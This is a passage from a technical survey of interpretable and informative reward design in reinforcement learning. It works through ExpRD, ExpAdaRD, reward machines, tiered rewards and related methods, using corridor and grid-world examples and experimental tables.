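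This reward isn't potential-based. Stepping right earns no bonus, so each state's potential would have to be 0.9 times that of the next. The potential after leaving is 0, so all the potentials would be 0 and there could be no penalty for stepping left. According to Ng and colleagues, any addition that is not potential-based may make a suboptimal policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. Here the designer does know that stepping left is always a mistake.

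An even simpler dense reward can help the agent without indicating which way to go. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996) shows that penalising every action can make a search for a goal tractable where earlier work had found it exponentially slow. With a penalty of −1 per step and Q-values that start at 0, trying an action lowers its Q-value, so the agent turns to actions it hasn't tried. The h-step gap doesn't capture this kind of help. Away from the goal, the gap at h = 0 is still 0 because the penalty is the same for all actions.

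Potentials can also be easy to read. For a grid where moves succeed 80% of the time, Klassen's slides describe a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. Without discounting, the shaping term is 1.25 for each cell the agent moves closer to the goal and −1.25 for each cell it moves away. The designer adds only one weight on one named feature, and the shaping is still guaranteed not to change the optimal policy.

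Discounting makes such a reward harder to read. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the potential is minus the number of steps to the exit. An agent ten steps away then earns 10 − 0.9 × 11 = 0.1 for moving one step further away. Moving one step closer earns more, 1.9, but the positive reward for moving away would mislead a reader. Müller and Kudenko show that continuous potentials always produce some rewards with the wrong sign.

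### When the features point the wrong way

Now suppose there is a key in state 1, the agent starts in state 3, and the exit opens only for an agent with the key. The agent should go left twice, pick up the key on arrival and then go right five times. Under "10 for leaving, −1 for stepping left", this plan has a return of 5.31 − 1.90 = 3.41, so it is better than staying put. But the first correct step gets a reward of −1, compared with 0 for the wrong step. The gap for stepping right is negative at h = 0, 1 and 2, and becomes positive only at h = 3, when the agent that went the wrong way has had to take an extra step left. With a penalty of 3 instead of 1, the plan's return falls to −0.39, and the best policy is never to fetch the key.

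Changing the weights cannot fix this. In state 3, the agent should go left without the key and right with it, but the features are the same in both cases. If two states have the same features for every action but require different actions, no choice of weights can make the correct action look best in both.

Adding "has key", which the LINEK tree also tests, solves the problem with three weights: 10 for leaving with the key, −1 for stepping left with it, and −1 for stepping right without it. The correct action then has the highest immediate reward in every state.

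The designer could use fewer weights by defining the feature "moves away from the next target", but the reader would then need to know how the program determines the target. At the extreme, the designer could use the optimal advantage as the only feature, with a weight of 1. That reward is identical to the fully shaped one, so it is just as informative, but a reader would learn nothing from it about what the agent is supposed to do. Whether a compact reward can also be informative therefore depends on whether features that people understand can separate the situations that call for different actions.

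## How can a designer find the most helpful reward within a fixed structure?

Even with good features, a designer still has to choose the reward values. In the 49-cell ROOM grid, a designer who may reward five cells besides the goal can choose those cells in about 1.7 million ways, and then has to set a value for each of the four actions in each cell. With two methods, ExpRD and ExpAdaRD, the designer fixes the form of the reward, and an optimisation program searches rewards of that form for the most informative one that keeps the right behaviour optimal.

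### Scoring a reward by how soon mistakes show

Devidze and colleagues introduced ExpRD, short for explicable reward design, in 2021. It builds on the h-step gap δ_h(s,a), which measures how much better the correct action looks than action a when the agent counts only the rewards up to step h. Every wrong action also has a long-run loss δ*(s,a) under the original reward. If the gap at horizon h is smaller than that loss, the agent underestimates the mistake, and the shortfall is

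max(0, δ*(s,a) − δ_h(s,a)).

The informativeness score is the negative of the sum of these shortfalls over all states, all wrong actions and a chosen set of horizons, so the highest possible score is 0. Potential-based shaping with the optimal values reaches this maximum because it makes the gap equal to the long-run loss at every horizon.

In the five-state corridor, a step to the left loses 0.66, 1.39, 1.54, 1.71 and 1.90 in states 1 to 5, respectively. The horizons here are 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32, as in Devidze and colleagues' main experiments. At horizon 1, the agent counts two rewards, which is enough to reach the exit from states 4 and 5, so those states have no shortfall. From states 1, 2 and 3, it sees only zeros whichever way it goes, so each shortfall equals the full loss. There are no shortfalls at the longer horizons, so the original reward scores about −3.6.

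### Keeping the right behaviour optimal

The program may not raise the score by changing the task. The designer first picks one or more policies that are optimal under the original reward. In each state, a chosen policy's action must beat every non-optimal action under the new reward by at least the smallest such margin under the original reward. No single reward may exceed a cap. Together, these conditions guarantee policy invariance, but with ExpRD, unlike potential-based shaping, some of the originally optimal policies may no longer be optimal.

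Suppose the designer of the corridor may add rewards in state 3, and the cap is 10. A bonus of 1 for stepping right there would break the condition in state 4, because an agent in state 4 could step back to collect it. Stepping back would then be worth 8.19, compared with 9 for going on, so the margin in state 4 would fall from 1.71 to 0.81. A penalty of 1.54 for stepping left in state 3 removes that state's shortfall without breaking the condition anywhere.

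If the designer may add rewards in both state 2 and state 3, the program can remove all the shortfalls without adding rewards in a third state. It can give 1.39 for stepping right in state 2 and −2.79 for stepping left in state 3. An agent in state 1 can now see the bonus one step ahead, and the penalty for going back outweighs the bonus it could collect again.

Once the designer has chosen the states, standard software can easily find the best reward values. This is because the conditions are linear in the rewards and the score is concave, so any local maximum is also a global maximum.

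### Choosing the states greedily

Choosing the states is harder. ExpRD allows rewards on at most B states besides the goal. It tries each candidate state in turn, solves for the best reward values, keeps the state that raises the score most, and repeats until it has chosen B states. For five cells in ROOM, this means solving 230 problems instead of the 1.7 million needed to try every combination. A designer who already thinks certain cells matter can add a bonus for them to the score.

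A greedy search can miss the best combination, so Devidze and colleagues prove a lower bound on its result. The bound concerns the improvement over a reward with no extra states:

greedy improvement ≥ (1 − e^(−c)) × best possible improvement, where c = κ · (m/M) · d² / (D² + d²).

The lower and upper limits on how strongly the score curves downward for sparse rewards are m and M. To obtain a positive m, Devidze and colleagues subtract a small multiple of the squared rewards from the score. The least steepness of the score with respect to the rewards in any unused state is d, and the greatest steepness with respect to the rewards in states already in use is D. κ describes how far the program can raise or lower all the rewards in an unused state without breaking a condition. If c is 1, the greedy search achieves at least 63% of the best improvement. If c is 0.1, the guarantee is only about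 10%.

These assumptions are strong. In the corridor, the original reward meets the margin conditions with no slack. Raising the rewards in state 3 makes it more attractive to return there from state 4, and lowering them reduces the loss from delaying in state 2. So κ and c are both 0, and the bound gives no guarantee, even though the greedy search does find the best states. The score also has a sharp corner wherever a shortfall reaches zero, so no finite M exists. The theorem helps to explain when a greedy search should work, but it doesn't cover the experiments that follow.

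### How learning speed changes with the budget

In the ROOM experiment, the agent had to move through rooms to a goal in the top right corner, where one action earned 10 and ended the episode. One move in ten was replaced by a different one at random, and an episode lasted at most 50 moves. The agent trained on the designed reward using Q-learning, but Devidze and colleagues always measured its performance with the original reward. Devidze gives the detailed results in his thesis, averaged over 40 runs. In the table, the score is an average rather than a sum, and the last three columns show how many episodes the agent needed to reach a given share of the total expected reward.

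| Reward used in training | Cells with a reward | Score | 25% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | −0.156 | 1,688 | 6,752 | 20,570 |
| Hand-written values in 5 hand-picked cells | 6 | −0.112 | 1,010 | never | never |
| ExpRD values in the same 5 cells | 6 | −0.107 | 49 | 773 | 14,252 |
| ExpRD, 3 cells of its own choice | 4 | −0.084 | 177 | 474 | 1,514 |
| ExpRD, 5 cells of its own choice | 6 | −0.071 | 37 | 280 | 822 |
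| ExpRD, no limit on cells | 49 | 0 | 9 | 48 | 90 |
| Shaping based on the hand-written reward | 49 | −0.080 | 35 | 79 | 146 |
| Full shaping with the optimal values | 49 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 15 |

Three extra cells cut the time to reach 95% by a factor of about 14, and five cut it by a factor of 25. But learning from a sparse reward is still much slower than learning from a dense one. The agent with five extra cells needs about 55 times as many episodes as the agent with full shaping.

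The choice of cells matters as much as their number. In the hand-picked version, Devidze gave the highest scores to the goal and the four openings between rooms, and lower scores to the centres of the rooms. These are sensible landmarks, but with the same limit on the number of cells, the agent reached 95% about 17 times faster when the program picked them. The program also chose openings between rooms, without being told which cells were important.

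Comparing the two rows with identical cells separates the effect of the values from that of the locations. The agent got stuck with the hand-written values but eventually learned the task with the optimised ones, although the last part took a long time.

The score predicts learning speed fairly well, but not perfectly. ExpRD without a limit on cells and full shaping both get a perfect score of 0, yet one takes six times as long as the other to reach 95%. This is probably because the set of horizons starts at 1, so a reward can score perfectly even when the correct action doesn't look best immediately. In the corridor, the two-state reward scores 0 even though both moves in state 4 earn nothing at first. Shaping based on the hand-written reward also reaches 95% sooner than the five-cell ExpRD reward, despite a lower score. The designed rewards still helped when Devidze varied the score's formula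 in six ways and tried three sets of horizons, so the results don't seem to depend on one particular formula or set of horizons.

### From cells to a continuous line

Listing a condition for every state and action becomes impractical in large environments, and Devidze and colleagues name this as the main obstacle to scaling. They therefore group similar states, design a reward for the groups and give every state its group's reward.

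They tested this on LINEK, where the agent moves along a line from 0 to 1, picks up a key between 0.1 and 0.2 and takes it to a goal between 0.9 and 1. They cut the line into 20 slices, which gives 40 groups because the agent either has the key or doesn't. The Q-learning agent itself used 100 slices. With the original reward, it didn't learn the task in any of the reported curves. It did learn when they added rewards in five more groups, including a large bonus for picking up the key in the right place. Devidze also trained a neural network on the exact location, using a method that adjusts the policy directly. The designed rewards helped there too, though somewhat less, and he notes that the guarantee about optimal policies may not hold for such an agent.

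Grouping weakens the guarantee in any case. If rewards within a group differ by at most ε_R and the chances of reaching other groups by at most ε_T, a policy that is optimal under the designed reward can lose up to

2ε_R/(1−γ)² + γ·ε_T·R_max/(2(1−γ)³),

where R_max is the cap on rewards. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a cap of 10, an ε_T of just 0.001 permits a loss of 38, when the most the agent can ever earn is 10. In LINEK, ε_T is much larger. A step moves the agent by about 0.075, so steps to the right from 0.01 and 0.04, which lie in the same slice, end in different slices. The good results in LINEK are therefore evidence about LINEK and not a consequence of the theorem.

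### A reward that follows the learner

ExpRD designs one reward before training, without using information about the agent. But an agent that has already learned to leave the first room no longer needs guidance there. In 2024, Devidze and colleagues proposed ExpAdaRD, which repeatedly redesigns the reward to suit the agent's current policy.

The ideal test of a candidate reward would be to let the learner train on it for one step and see how much its policy improves. Doing this for every candidate would take too long, so Devidze and colleagues worked out the answer mathematically for a simple learner. This learner stores a preference for each action in each state, converts the preferences into probabilities and makes one small adjustment in the direction that increases its reward. The benefit of a reward then depends on how far it moves each preference and how much that preference affects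 performance. Both effects are small for an action that the learner rarely takes, so the probability of the action enters twice. The contribution of a state s to the score is

w(s) · Σ_a π(a|s)² · [A(s,a) − Ā(s)] · [R(s,a) − R̄(s)].

π(a|s) is the learner's probability of taking action a in state s, and A(s,a) is the advantage of that action for the target policy under the original reward. Ā(s) and R̄(s) are the average advantage and the average designed reward over the learner's choices. The weight w(s) is the product of how often the target policy visits the state and how often the learner does. The score is high when the reward favours the same actions as the target policy in states that both policies visit. This version, which Devidze and colleagues used in practice, counts only immediate rewards.

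In state 4 of the corridor, stepping right has an advantage of 0 and stepping left has −1.71. In this example, the designed reward is +1 for right and −1 for left, and w(s) is 1. A learner that picks each direction half the time has an average advantage of −0.855 and an average reward of 0. Stepping right contributes 0.25 × 0.855 × 1 = 0.214, and stepping left contributes 0.25 × (−0.855) × (−1) = 0.214, for a total of 0.43.

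| Learner's probability of stepping right | Score of the same reward |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.43 |
| 90% | 0.055 |
| 99% | 0.0007 |
| 10% | 0.055 |

As the learner improves from 50% to 90%, the score falls to about an eighth, and the program gains more by improving the reward in other states. This matters only when improving the reward in one state can worsen it in another, for example because several cells share one weight. If every cell had its own weights and no conditions linked the cells, the program could optimise each one separately.

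The last row shows a weakness: a learner that steps the wrong way 90% of the time needs the most help, but the program scores helping it no higher than helping one that is right 90% of the time. The criterion is accurate for a single small adjustment, which barely changes a policy that strongly prefers one action, but it leaves out that many adjustments in a row might correct the mistake. The visit weights have a similar effect. If a LINEK agent never picks up the key, every state in which it holds the key has a weight of 0, so setting good rewards there doesn't improve the program's objective until the learner starts reaching those states.

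### Experiments with regions and a tree

For ExpAdaRD, Devidze and colleagues restricted the reward for ROOM to the ten regions with their 40 weights, and the reward for LINEK to the five-node tree with its 15 weights, rather than limiting the number of states with rewards. In both cases, no action's advantage may be higher under the new reward than under the original, so every mistake lowers the expected return by at least as much as before.

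The experiments compared ExpAdaRD with three fixed rewards: the original one, one that met all the conditions but wasn't designed to be informative, and one designed with the ExpRD score for the same regions or tree. All the designed rewards had the same structure, so the comparison doesn't simply favour the method with more weights. The learner in each case was REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes successful actions more probable. It either started by choosing actions at random or was one of five learners that tended to choose suboptimal actions in different places. These learners had a 50% chance of choosing a suboptimal action at various openings between rooms in ROOM, and a 70% chance in various states in LINEK.

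The learning curves average over 40 runs in ROOM and 30 in LINEK. In both environments, both kinds of learner reached good behaviour faster with the adaptive reward than with any fixed reward. The advantage in ROOM was larger for the varied group, as expected if a fixed reward can't suit learners with different habits.

But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of ExpAdaRD's new score from the effect of recalculating the reward throughout training, because none of the three baselines uses the new score just once, at the start. In the main experiments, the program updated the reward every five rounds. When Devidze and colleagues updated it only every 100 or 1,000 rounds, the results varied less and overall performance didn't suffer. Frequent updates therefore seem to matter little, and some of the gain may come from the new score.

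### What coarse regions cannot express

Regions keep the reward short, but they limit the guidance it can give, and the conditions that preserve the optimal policy limit it further. Suppose cells X and Y are in the same region. From X, the agent should go up through an opening, and moving right hits a wall. From Y, it should go right, and moving up hits a wall. Both cells have a value of 8, and the discount factor is 0.95. Hitting the wall wastes one step, which lowers the return by 8 − 0.95 × 8 = 0.4.

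The designer wants to encourage the agent to go right from Y. But a bonus of 0.3 for moving right applies to the whole region, so an agent in X earns 0.3 every time it hits the wall. That mistake then reduces its return by 0.1 instead of 0.4, which the conditions forbid. A penalty of 0.3 for moving up fails too, because the correct move from X is then worth 7.7 and delaying it by a step loses only 0.385. By the same reasoning, the designer can't favour up over right to help the agent in X.

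The program can only penalise the actions that are wrong in both cells, here left and down, unless rewards in other regions compensate. The agent still has to learn when to go up and when to go right, and it can only learn this from rewards further away. Smaller regions would solve the problem but leave more weights to read. Without the conditions, the program could give stronger guidance in Y, but the agent in X might learn to walk into a wall.

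Designers can therefore test a proposed set of regions or a tree by checking whether the correct action is the same throughout each group. If it isn't, better optimisation won't help much, and they need to split the group or add a feature. Devidze and colleagues leave the automatic search for good groups to future work.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Devidze and colleagues also prove that a learner trained with ExpAdaRD reaches the desired policy in a number of rounds proportional to the number of actions. The size of the grid doesn't affect this number, which sounds like a large speed-up.

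The proof covers a much simpler setting than the experiments. Each state-action pair has its own reward, and the only restriction is a cap on its size, so there are no regions, no tree and no conditions to preserve the optimal policy. The learner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, breaking ties at random, and starts by choosing all actions equally often. In the worst case, the designer gives the worst action the lowest possible reward in the first round, and the learner drops it. The designer then does the same to the next-worst action, and so on until only the best remain. The score ignores actions that the learner never takes, so the proof also relies on the designer continuing to penalise dropped actions.

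Such a learner doesn't need an adaptive reward. If the designer used the target policy's advantages as a fixed reward, scaled to fit under the cap, the learner would pick the best action in every state after one round. The theorem confirms that the score guides the designer toward helpful rewards. It gives no reason to expect that changing the reward during training works better than a good fixed reward, and it doesn't establish how much a short, readable form slows learning.

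### Who could use these methods

Both methods require a designer who can already solve the task. ExpRD needs the optimal actions and a measure of how much worse every other action is, and ExpAdaRD needs a target policy and its advantages. Devidze and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't require this policy to be optimal, because the learner ends up with an improved version of it, but it still has to be good. A designer with such a policy could often just copy it into the agent.

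The methods make more sense when copying is impossible, especially when the learner is a person. Devidze suggests educational games and surgical training simulators, where a teacher who knows the right moves could choose a few informative rewards for a student. To use ExpAdaRD, the teacher would also have to estimate how likely the student is to take each action in each situation. With an artificial agent, a program can read these probabilities directly.

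No people took part in these experiments, either to learn from the rewards or to read them. Devidze lists studies with human learners as future work. The claim that the rewards are interpretable therefore rests on their form, which is a handful of cells, ten regions or a five-node tree. The experiments measure how fast agents learn from these rewards, but not whether a person reading one can predict what an agent will do or spot an error in the reward.

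### The cost of a changing reward

An adaptive reward is harder to read than a fixed one, even if each version has the same number of weights. A fixed reward for ROOM has 40 weights, which a reader needs to go through once. The ROOM experiments with ExpAdaRD ran for at least 200,000 episodes. With one episode per round and an update every five rounds, 200,000 episodes could produce up to 40,000 versions of the reward, with 1.6 million weights in total. To learn why the agent developed a habit around episode 3,000, a reader has to find the versions used at that time.

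The weights also become harder to interpret. In a fixed reward, a weight near 0 suggests that an action doesn't matter much in that region. In an adaptive reward, it might mean that the learner has already mastered the region, rarely goes there or is so set in a bad habit that the program puts the reward elsewhere. The reader can't tell these cases apart without a record of the learner's policy at that time.

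A program can do part of the audit by checking that every version meets the conditions that preserve the optimal policy. A reader who trusts the target policy then doesn't need to worry that a version rewards the wrong final behaviour. But the conditions apply to each version separately, and Devidze and colleagues warn that changing the reward during training could make learning unstable. Theoretical work has so far done little to clarify this risk.

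The simplest remedy is to update the reward less often. Updating every 1,000 rounds would produce 200 versions in the same training run instead of 40,000, and in the experiments this did not reduce performance. An engineer could store each version with the learner's policy and review only the weights that changed. But 200 versions of 40 weights still add up to 8,000 numbers, far more than the 196 in a complete reward table for the same grid.

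## Can a readable reward also teach quickly?

ExpRD and ExpAdaRD search for the most helpful reward values within a fixed, readable form, and both need an expert who has already solved the task. Other researchers try to avoid the trade-off between readability and learning speed with less expert knowledge. Some look for short forms of reward that also help the agent learn. Others let people read a simple reward while the agent trains on a different one.

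### Letting the agent read the reward too

Someone usually has to program a reward function, but the agent sees only the numbers it produces. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) proposed showing the agent the program's structure too. A reward machine is a small automaton that divides a task into stages and moves between them in response to events the agent can detect, such as reaching an office. The same step in the environment can then earn different rewards at different stages, as *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) explains.

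Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a five-cell corridor and has to fetch coffee from a machine in cell 1 and deliver it to an office in cell 5. The reward machine has two rules, and any step that matches neither earns 0 and leaves the stage unchanged.

| Stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | Robot reaches cell 1 | Has coffee | 0 |
| Has coffee | Robot reaches cell 5 | Finished | 10 |

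The robot chooses its action based on both its cell and the stage, so it can learn to go left when it has no coffee and right when it does.

Suppose the robot walks from cell 3 to the office without any coffee. It earns no reward, so ordinary Q-learning learns nothing about deliveries from the trip. CRM, Toro Icarte and colleagues' method, also works out what the same steps would have earned at every other stage. Stepping from cell 4 to cell 5 with coffee would have earned 10, so CRM sets the Q-value of that step to 10 (if each update fully replaces the old value). After a second such walk, the Q-value of stepping right from cell 3 with coffee is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The robot has therefore learned part of the delivery route before it first picks up coffee.

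Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that CRM with tabular Q-learning converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The reused steps don't distort learning because they follow the same transition probabilities as real ones. But they help only when the agent can gather experience at one stage that is useful at another. If a locked door blocks the way to the goal, the robot can't gather experience of the far side until it has the key.

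In the experiments, the ordinary learner received the same rewards and could see the current stage but didn't know the rules, so any advantage of CRM comes from knowing the rules, not from a better reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues report learning curves rather than a single speed-up factor. In an office grid with four tasks, CRM quickly learned to solve all of them optimally and did far better than ordinary Q-learning. The gap was larger in a Minecraft-like grid with ten tasks and sparser rewards. Another test used a simulated cheetah-like robot that earned a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points. With CRM it averaged nine laps per episode by the end of training, while the ordinary learner was still no better than random after 30 million steps.

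CRM needs less experience but more computation, because it makes one update per stage after every step. Training on all ten Minecraft-like tasks took 49 minutes, compared with 1.3 minutes for ordinary Q-learning. CRM also performed poorly when the cheetah had to pass a chain of checkpoints and earned its reward only at the last one. A hierarchical method that trains a separate policy for each transition of the machine did better on that task. However, that method doesn't account for what comes after the next transition, so in the lap task the cheetah ran at full speed to each end, overshot and averaged only about six laps.

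A reward machine is easy to read if the task has few stages, but the number of stages can grow quickly. In one experiment, the agent had to touch a red ball and then a green one, a blue ball and then a cyan one, and a magenta ball and then a yellow one, with the three pairs in any order. This task can be described in one sentence, but its reward machine needs 27 stages, including the final one, because the agent can have touched zero, one or two balls of each pair. Toro Icarte and colleagues point to tools that translate several formal languages into reward machines, so a person could check a short formula while the agent learns from the resulting machine.

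Readers also can't tell from the rules whether the robot detects events correctly. If a camera mistakes a meeting room for the office, the robot will be rewarded for delivering coffee to the wrong room. Toro Icarte and colleagues assume perfect detectors, which they call unrealistic for many real problems. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) studies this problem.

### Ranking states in tiers

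Reward machines leave the reward sparse and change how the agent learns, whereas *Tiered Reward* (Zhou, Raman and colleagues, 2022) changes the reward without changing the learner. The designer sorts states into tiers from worst to best, and every state in a tier gets the same reward.

A reward function can rank states in the right order and still lead to a bad policy. Suppose an agent gets −1 in lava, −0.9 in an ordinary state and 0 at the goal, and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent next to the lava and three steps from the goal gets a discounted total of −2.44 if it walks to the goal, but −1.8 if it steps into the lava, which ends the episode. Zhou and colleagues sampled 1,000 rewards with the right order for a small grid with lava, and 90.5% of them led to a policy that was clearly worse than another available one.

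By "clearly worse" they mean that the other policy does at least as well on two measures at every point in time, and strictly better somewhere. The measures are the probability of having reached the goal and the probability of having avoided the lava so far. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy beats it in this way. With three tiers, the following condition guarantees a Pareto-optimal policy:

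r_lava < r_ordinary / (1 − γ) < r_goal.

The middle term is the return from wandering through ordinary states forever. Reaching the goal must give a higher return than that, and entering the lava must give a lower one. In the example, wandering forever gives a return of −9, so a reward of −1 for lava is far too high.

With more than three tiers, Zhou and colleagues use a stricter rule under which no reward is positive. For γ = 0.9, each tier's penalty must be more than ten times that of the tier above. In Flag Grid, the agent collects four flags in order and then goes to the goal, so there is one tier for each number of flags collected, from zero to four, and one for the goal. The rewards, from best tier to worst, could be 0, −1, −11, −111, −1,111 and −11,111. A reader needs to understand the tiers and six numbers, however large the grid is.

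The designer doesn't need to know the transition probabilities or the optimal policy, which is a big advantage over ExpRD, but the guarantee is weaker than policy invariance. If one route is more likely to reach the goal but also more likely to end in lava, both may be Pareto-optimal, and the theorem doesn't determine which one the agent will take.

The designer also has to choose the tiers carefully. Suppose the tiers depend on the straight-line distance to the goal, and a wall forces the agent to move away from the goal before it can get closer. Under the stricter rule, the agent is penalized more for a single step in the next tier down than for staying in its current tier forever. If every route to the goal passes through a lower tier, the best policy is to stay at the wall. The coffee robot would have the same problem if the tiers measured only its distance from the office. Tiers based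 on whether it has coffee would solve this.

Zhou and colleagues compared tiered rewards with a penalty of −1 per step and with the same penalty plus potential-based shaping, which used the tier rewards as potentials. In Flag Grid, a Q-learning agent learned fastest with the tiered reward. When its Q-values started at 0, it learned far more slowly with the shaped reward than with the plain step penalty. Starting the Q-values very high removed most of this difference, but the agent still learned fastest with the tiered reward. In three small grid worlds where a neural network learned from images, learning was also fastest overall with the tiered reward, although in one of them the shaped reward was ahead early in training.

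More tiers usually helped Q-learning, because they gave the agent more information. With neural networks, the large range of rewards caused trouble. For stability, Zhou and colleagues scaled all rewards to between −1 and 0. The six values above then become 0, −0.00009, −0.001, −0.01, −0.1 and −1, so an agent can barely tell the best tiers apart. In a grid with four rooms, five tiers worked best and adding more slowed learning. Zhou and colleagues show fast learning only by experiment and leave a proof to future work.

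### Better values for the same short list

Two rewards with the same features can also differ in how quickly an agent learns from them. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) generated about 10 million random rewards for a small grid with lava. Only about 5,000 made the target policy optimal, and a Q-learning agent learned much faster from some of these than from others.

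One property that predicts learning speed is what Sowerby and colleagues call the subjective discount. This is the lowest value to which the designer could reduce the environment's discount factor without changing the optimal policy. A low value means that an agent can choose correctly while looking only a short way ahead. The subjective discount resembles the h-step gap, but it gives one number for the whole reward. Sowerby and colleagues also want a large action gap, which is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions.

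Linear programming can find feature weights that make the target policy optimal under both discount factors and maximise the smallest action gap. For the lava grid, it kept the same three features but changed the weight for an ordinary step from −0.04 to −0.0223 and the weight for the goal from 1 to 0.6119, leaving lava at −1. Over 100,000 training steps, the agent preferred the correct action 88,364 times with the new weights, up from 83,666, which is 29% fewer wrong preferences.

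Larger gains in learning speed may need a longer list. Sowerby and colleagues tried several forms of reward on a line of 60 states with the goal at one end.

| Reward on the 60-state line | Values to read | Subjective discount |
|---|---|---|
| −1 per step | 1 | 0.925 |
| −1 per step, 1 at the goal | 2 | 0.924 |
| The same, with −0.7 at each of 19 subgoals | 3 | 0.951 |
| The same, with subgoal rewards that rise towards the goal | 21 | 0.823 |
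| A separate value for every state | 60 | 0.213 |

The agent learned more slowly with equal subgoal rewards than with none, so rewarding intermediate steps can slow learning. Rising subgoal rewards worked much better and can be summarised as "more reward closer to the goal", but giving every state its own value produced a jagged pattern that has no such summary. Another dense reward, chosen for its tiny action gap, did much worse than the optimised one.

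The program needs the target policy and the transition probabilities, so it has the same practical limitation as ExpRD. Zhou and colleagues, who include all three of these researchers, later called the approach impractical for this reason. But the results also support penalising each step and, if there are subgoals, giving larger rewards to those closer to the goal. A designer can follow this general advice without knowing the policy or the probabilities.

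### Rewards written as programs

A reward written as a program can express more than a list of weights, and an engineer can read it line by line. In *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (2022), Weichao Zhou and Wenchao Li let a person write the program's structure before learning begins and leave gaps for details that are hard to set by hand, such as the size of the reward for completing a subtask. Their algorithm fills the gaps so that an agent trained on the reward behaves like the expert in a set of demonstrations.

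Language models can write a whole reward program. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a description of a task and the simulator's source code. GPT-4 wrote several candidate rewards, the system trained an agent on each, and GPT-4 used the training statistics to write better ones. The final rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. However, the system could train agents on many candidates and keep the best one, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 writes better rewards than a person could with the same chance to test and revise.

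Generated code often has helpful names, but these can give a false sense of understanding. Suppose a program for a docking robot includes the term exp(−distance/0.1) under the name "closeness reward". At 10 centimetres from the dock the term is worth 0.37, but at one metre it is worth only 0.00005. The robot gets almost no guidance for most of its journey, which a reader could not tell from the name. If a second term rewards smooth movement with up to 0.5 per step, the robot might do best by standing still a metre away. To notice this, a reader has to calculate typical values of each term and add them up over an episode, which is manageable for two terms but much harder for ten that interact. A search that selects programs only by the trained agent's performance also does not favour short ones.

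### Reading one reward and training on another

Potential-based shaping lets a designer keep a simple reward for people to read and train the agent on a more informative version. Toro Icarte and colleagues automate this for reward machines. Their program treats the machine as a small task in which the agent can trigger any event, and calculates the value of each stage. It then uses the negative of that value as the stage's potential.

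In one example, an agent earns 1 for bringing coffee to an office. If it breaks a decoration on the way, the episode ends with no reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the stage without coffee has a potential of −0.9, the stage with coffee has −1, and all final stages have 0.

| Event | Reward people read | Reward the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Wanders without coffee | 0 | 0.09 |
| Picks up coffee | 0 | 0 |
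| Wanders with coffee | 0 | 0.10 |
| Breaks a decoration without coffee | 0 | 0.90 |
| Breaks a decoration with coffee | 0 | 1.00 |
| Delivers coffee | 1 | 2.00 |

The two rewards have the same optimal policies, although someone who read only the last column would conclude that the designer wanted the agent to break things. Wandering forever without coffee earns 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9, the same as breaking a decoration immediately, and a delivery earns more than either. The designer can't remove the reward for breaking a decoration by giving that ending a different potential, because the optimal policies are guaranteed to stay the same only if all endings have the same potential.

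This kind of shaping helped Q-learning and CRM in the grid worlds, but it made every method worse when the agent learned several tasks in a continuous world of moving balls.

### Turning a learned reward into a simpler one

Designers can also start from a complicated reward and look for a simple equivalent. Jenner and Gleave do this for rewards represented by neural networks. They add a shaping term to the learned reward, computed from a second function called the potential, and train the potential to make the sum as simple as possible. Their measures of simplicity include the average size of the rewards, which favours sparse rewards, and the average change between steps, which favours smooth ones. They recommend trying several measures and showing the user all the results, because a reward can be readable for different reasons.

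The choice of measure can matter even in the five-state corridor. The original reward has a single non-zero value, 10 for leaving. The fully shaped version has five penalties whose sizes add up to 7.19. A measure based on average size would therefore rate the shaped version as more readable, although most people would find the original easier to read. Jenner and Gleave also try the logarithm of 1 plus the size, which puts less weight on large values. This gives totals of 2.40 for the original and 4.37 for the shaped version, so the original rates as more readable. In their own grids, the two measures gave very similar results.

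Jenner and Gleave's method left noise in rewards learned from preference labels. They think this noise mostly reflects real errors in the learned rewards, because the method should have been able to simplify a reward that was just a shaped copy of a simple one. They checked this in mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill. The method produced clean results from shaped copies of the true reward but not from learned rewards.

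A broader definition of equivalence might remove more noise, but the simplified reward might then have different optimal policies from the original if the environment changed. Simplification also doesn't necessarily give the reader a rule. A grid is small enough to show the reward for every possible step, but for mountain car, Jenner and Gleave plotted the reward over time while an expert drove. That plot wouldn't show an error that affects only situations the expert avoids.

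### Agents that shape their own reward

Hand-made potentials require someone to know which states are promising. Several methods instead let the agent learn this during training. In *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments*, Memarian, Goo and colleagues (2021) rank recordings of the agent's own behavior by the original sparse reward. They fit a denser reward to this ranking, train the agent on it and repeat. Agents sometimes learned about as efficiently as they did from hand-designed dense rewards. Memarian and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the denser reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

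Devidze points out that such methods can fail when rewards are extremely sparse. If no recording has reached the goal, all have a return of 0 and cannot be ranked. *Exploration-Guided Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Rewards* (Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2022) addresses this with a method called ExploRS. It gives the agent a bonus for exploring and also learns an additional reward that is meant to increase the agent's return under the original reward. The bonus helps the agent find its first success, and the learned reward can then build on it.

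Each part makes up for a weakness in the other. An agent that trains only on exploration bonuses may never stop investigating something unpredictable, such as a television showing random noise. Devidze and colleagues report that ExploRS speeds up learning from sparse and noisy rewards. They tested it on a chain, on ROOM and on LINEK, with and without states designed to distract the agent. Their theoretical analysis covers only a special family of chains.

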